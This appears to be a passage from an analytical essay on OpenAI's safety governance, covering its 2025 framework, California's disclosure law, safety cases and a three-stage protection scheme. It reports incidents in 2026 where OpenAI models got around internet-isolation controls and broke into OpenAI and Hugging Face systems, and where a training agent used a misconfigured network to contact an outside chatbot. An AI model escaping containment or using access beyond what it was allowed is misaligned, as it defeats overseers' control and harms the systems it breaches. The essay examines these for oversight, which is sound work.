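They go too far when they call OpenAI's framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file". A statute is also only a text, but somebody outside the company can enforce it. The law has changed since OpenAI wrote the framework. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can't use this requirement to strengthen a weak framework, but a company that breaks its own published rules risks a penalty.

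Their criticism of the board's committee was also out of date. They say chief executive Sam Altman co-leads it, but he left the committee in September 2024, when OpenAI put it under an independent chair.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in 2026

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Like the feedback in UL 4600, this is a reasonable way to handle a hazard that nobody had listed, provided that the first failure isn't a disaster.

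A Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a more serious incident from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release did most of this.

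The problem was timing rather than the list, since OpenAI's short list included cybersecurity. The 2025 framework concentrates on the decision to release a model, and ties safeguards during development to the Critical threshold. A research model below that threshold, with no release planned, could do damage without ever reaching the framework's main checkpoint.

### From thresholds to safety cases

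OpenAI has since moved some of the assessment to an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. The initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

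A safety case addresses a broader question than the 2025 framework does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a company's framework is a policy for the whole organisation, whereas a safety case assesses one system. A team using the framework has to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold for one of the listed capabilities, while a team writing a safety case has to argue that a training run is safe enough. The team writing the safety case would therefore have to deal with an escape route from the test environment even if no list mentioned one.

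In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's protections for three stages. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞.

| Stage | Main protections | Tests before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it |
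| Use by staff | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |
| Public release | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | – |

The first row describes the largest change from the 2025 framework. OpenAI now says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access. Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. OpenAI also replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to behave.

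The reviews are required, but full safety cases are still only planned. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it is working on a framework to codify these practices. It also warns that they will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The same advisory group and board committee as before check the decisions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that regulators could use safety cases to assess whether a company complies with safety requirements, but they would need to see the full argument and enough of the evidence to challenge it.

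Precise commitments are easier to check. In August, OpenAI's new rule was to halt a process if its teams couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. On 20 September, an agent in training used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work.

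The rule may not have covered that kind of alert, or may not yet have been in force. But an outsider can compare 30 minutes with two and a half hours and ask for an explanation, which isn't possible with a promise to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. OpenAI has since built a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though that wouldn't help much if most of the delay in September came before the order.
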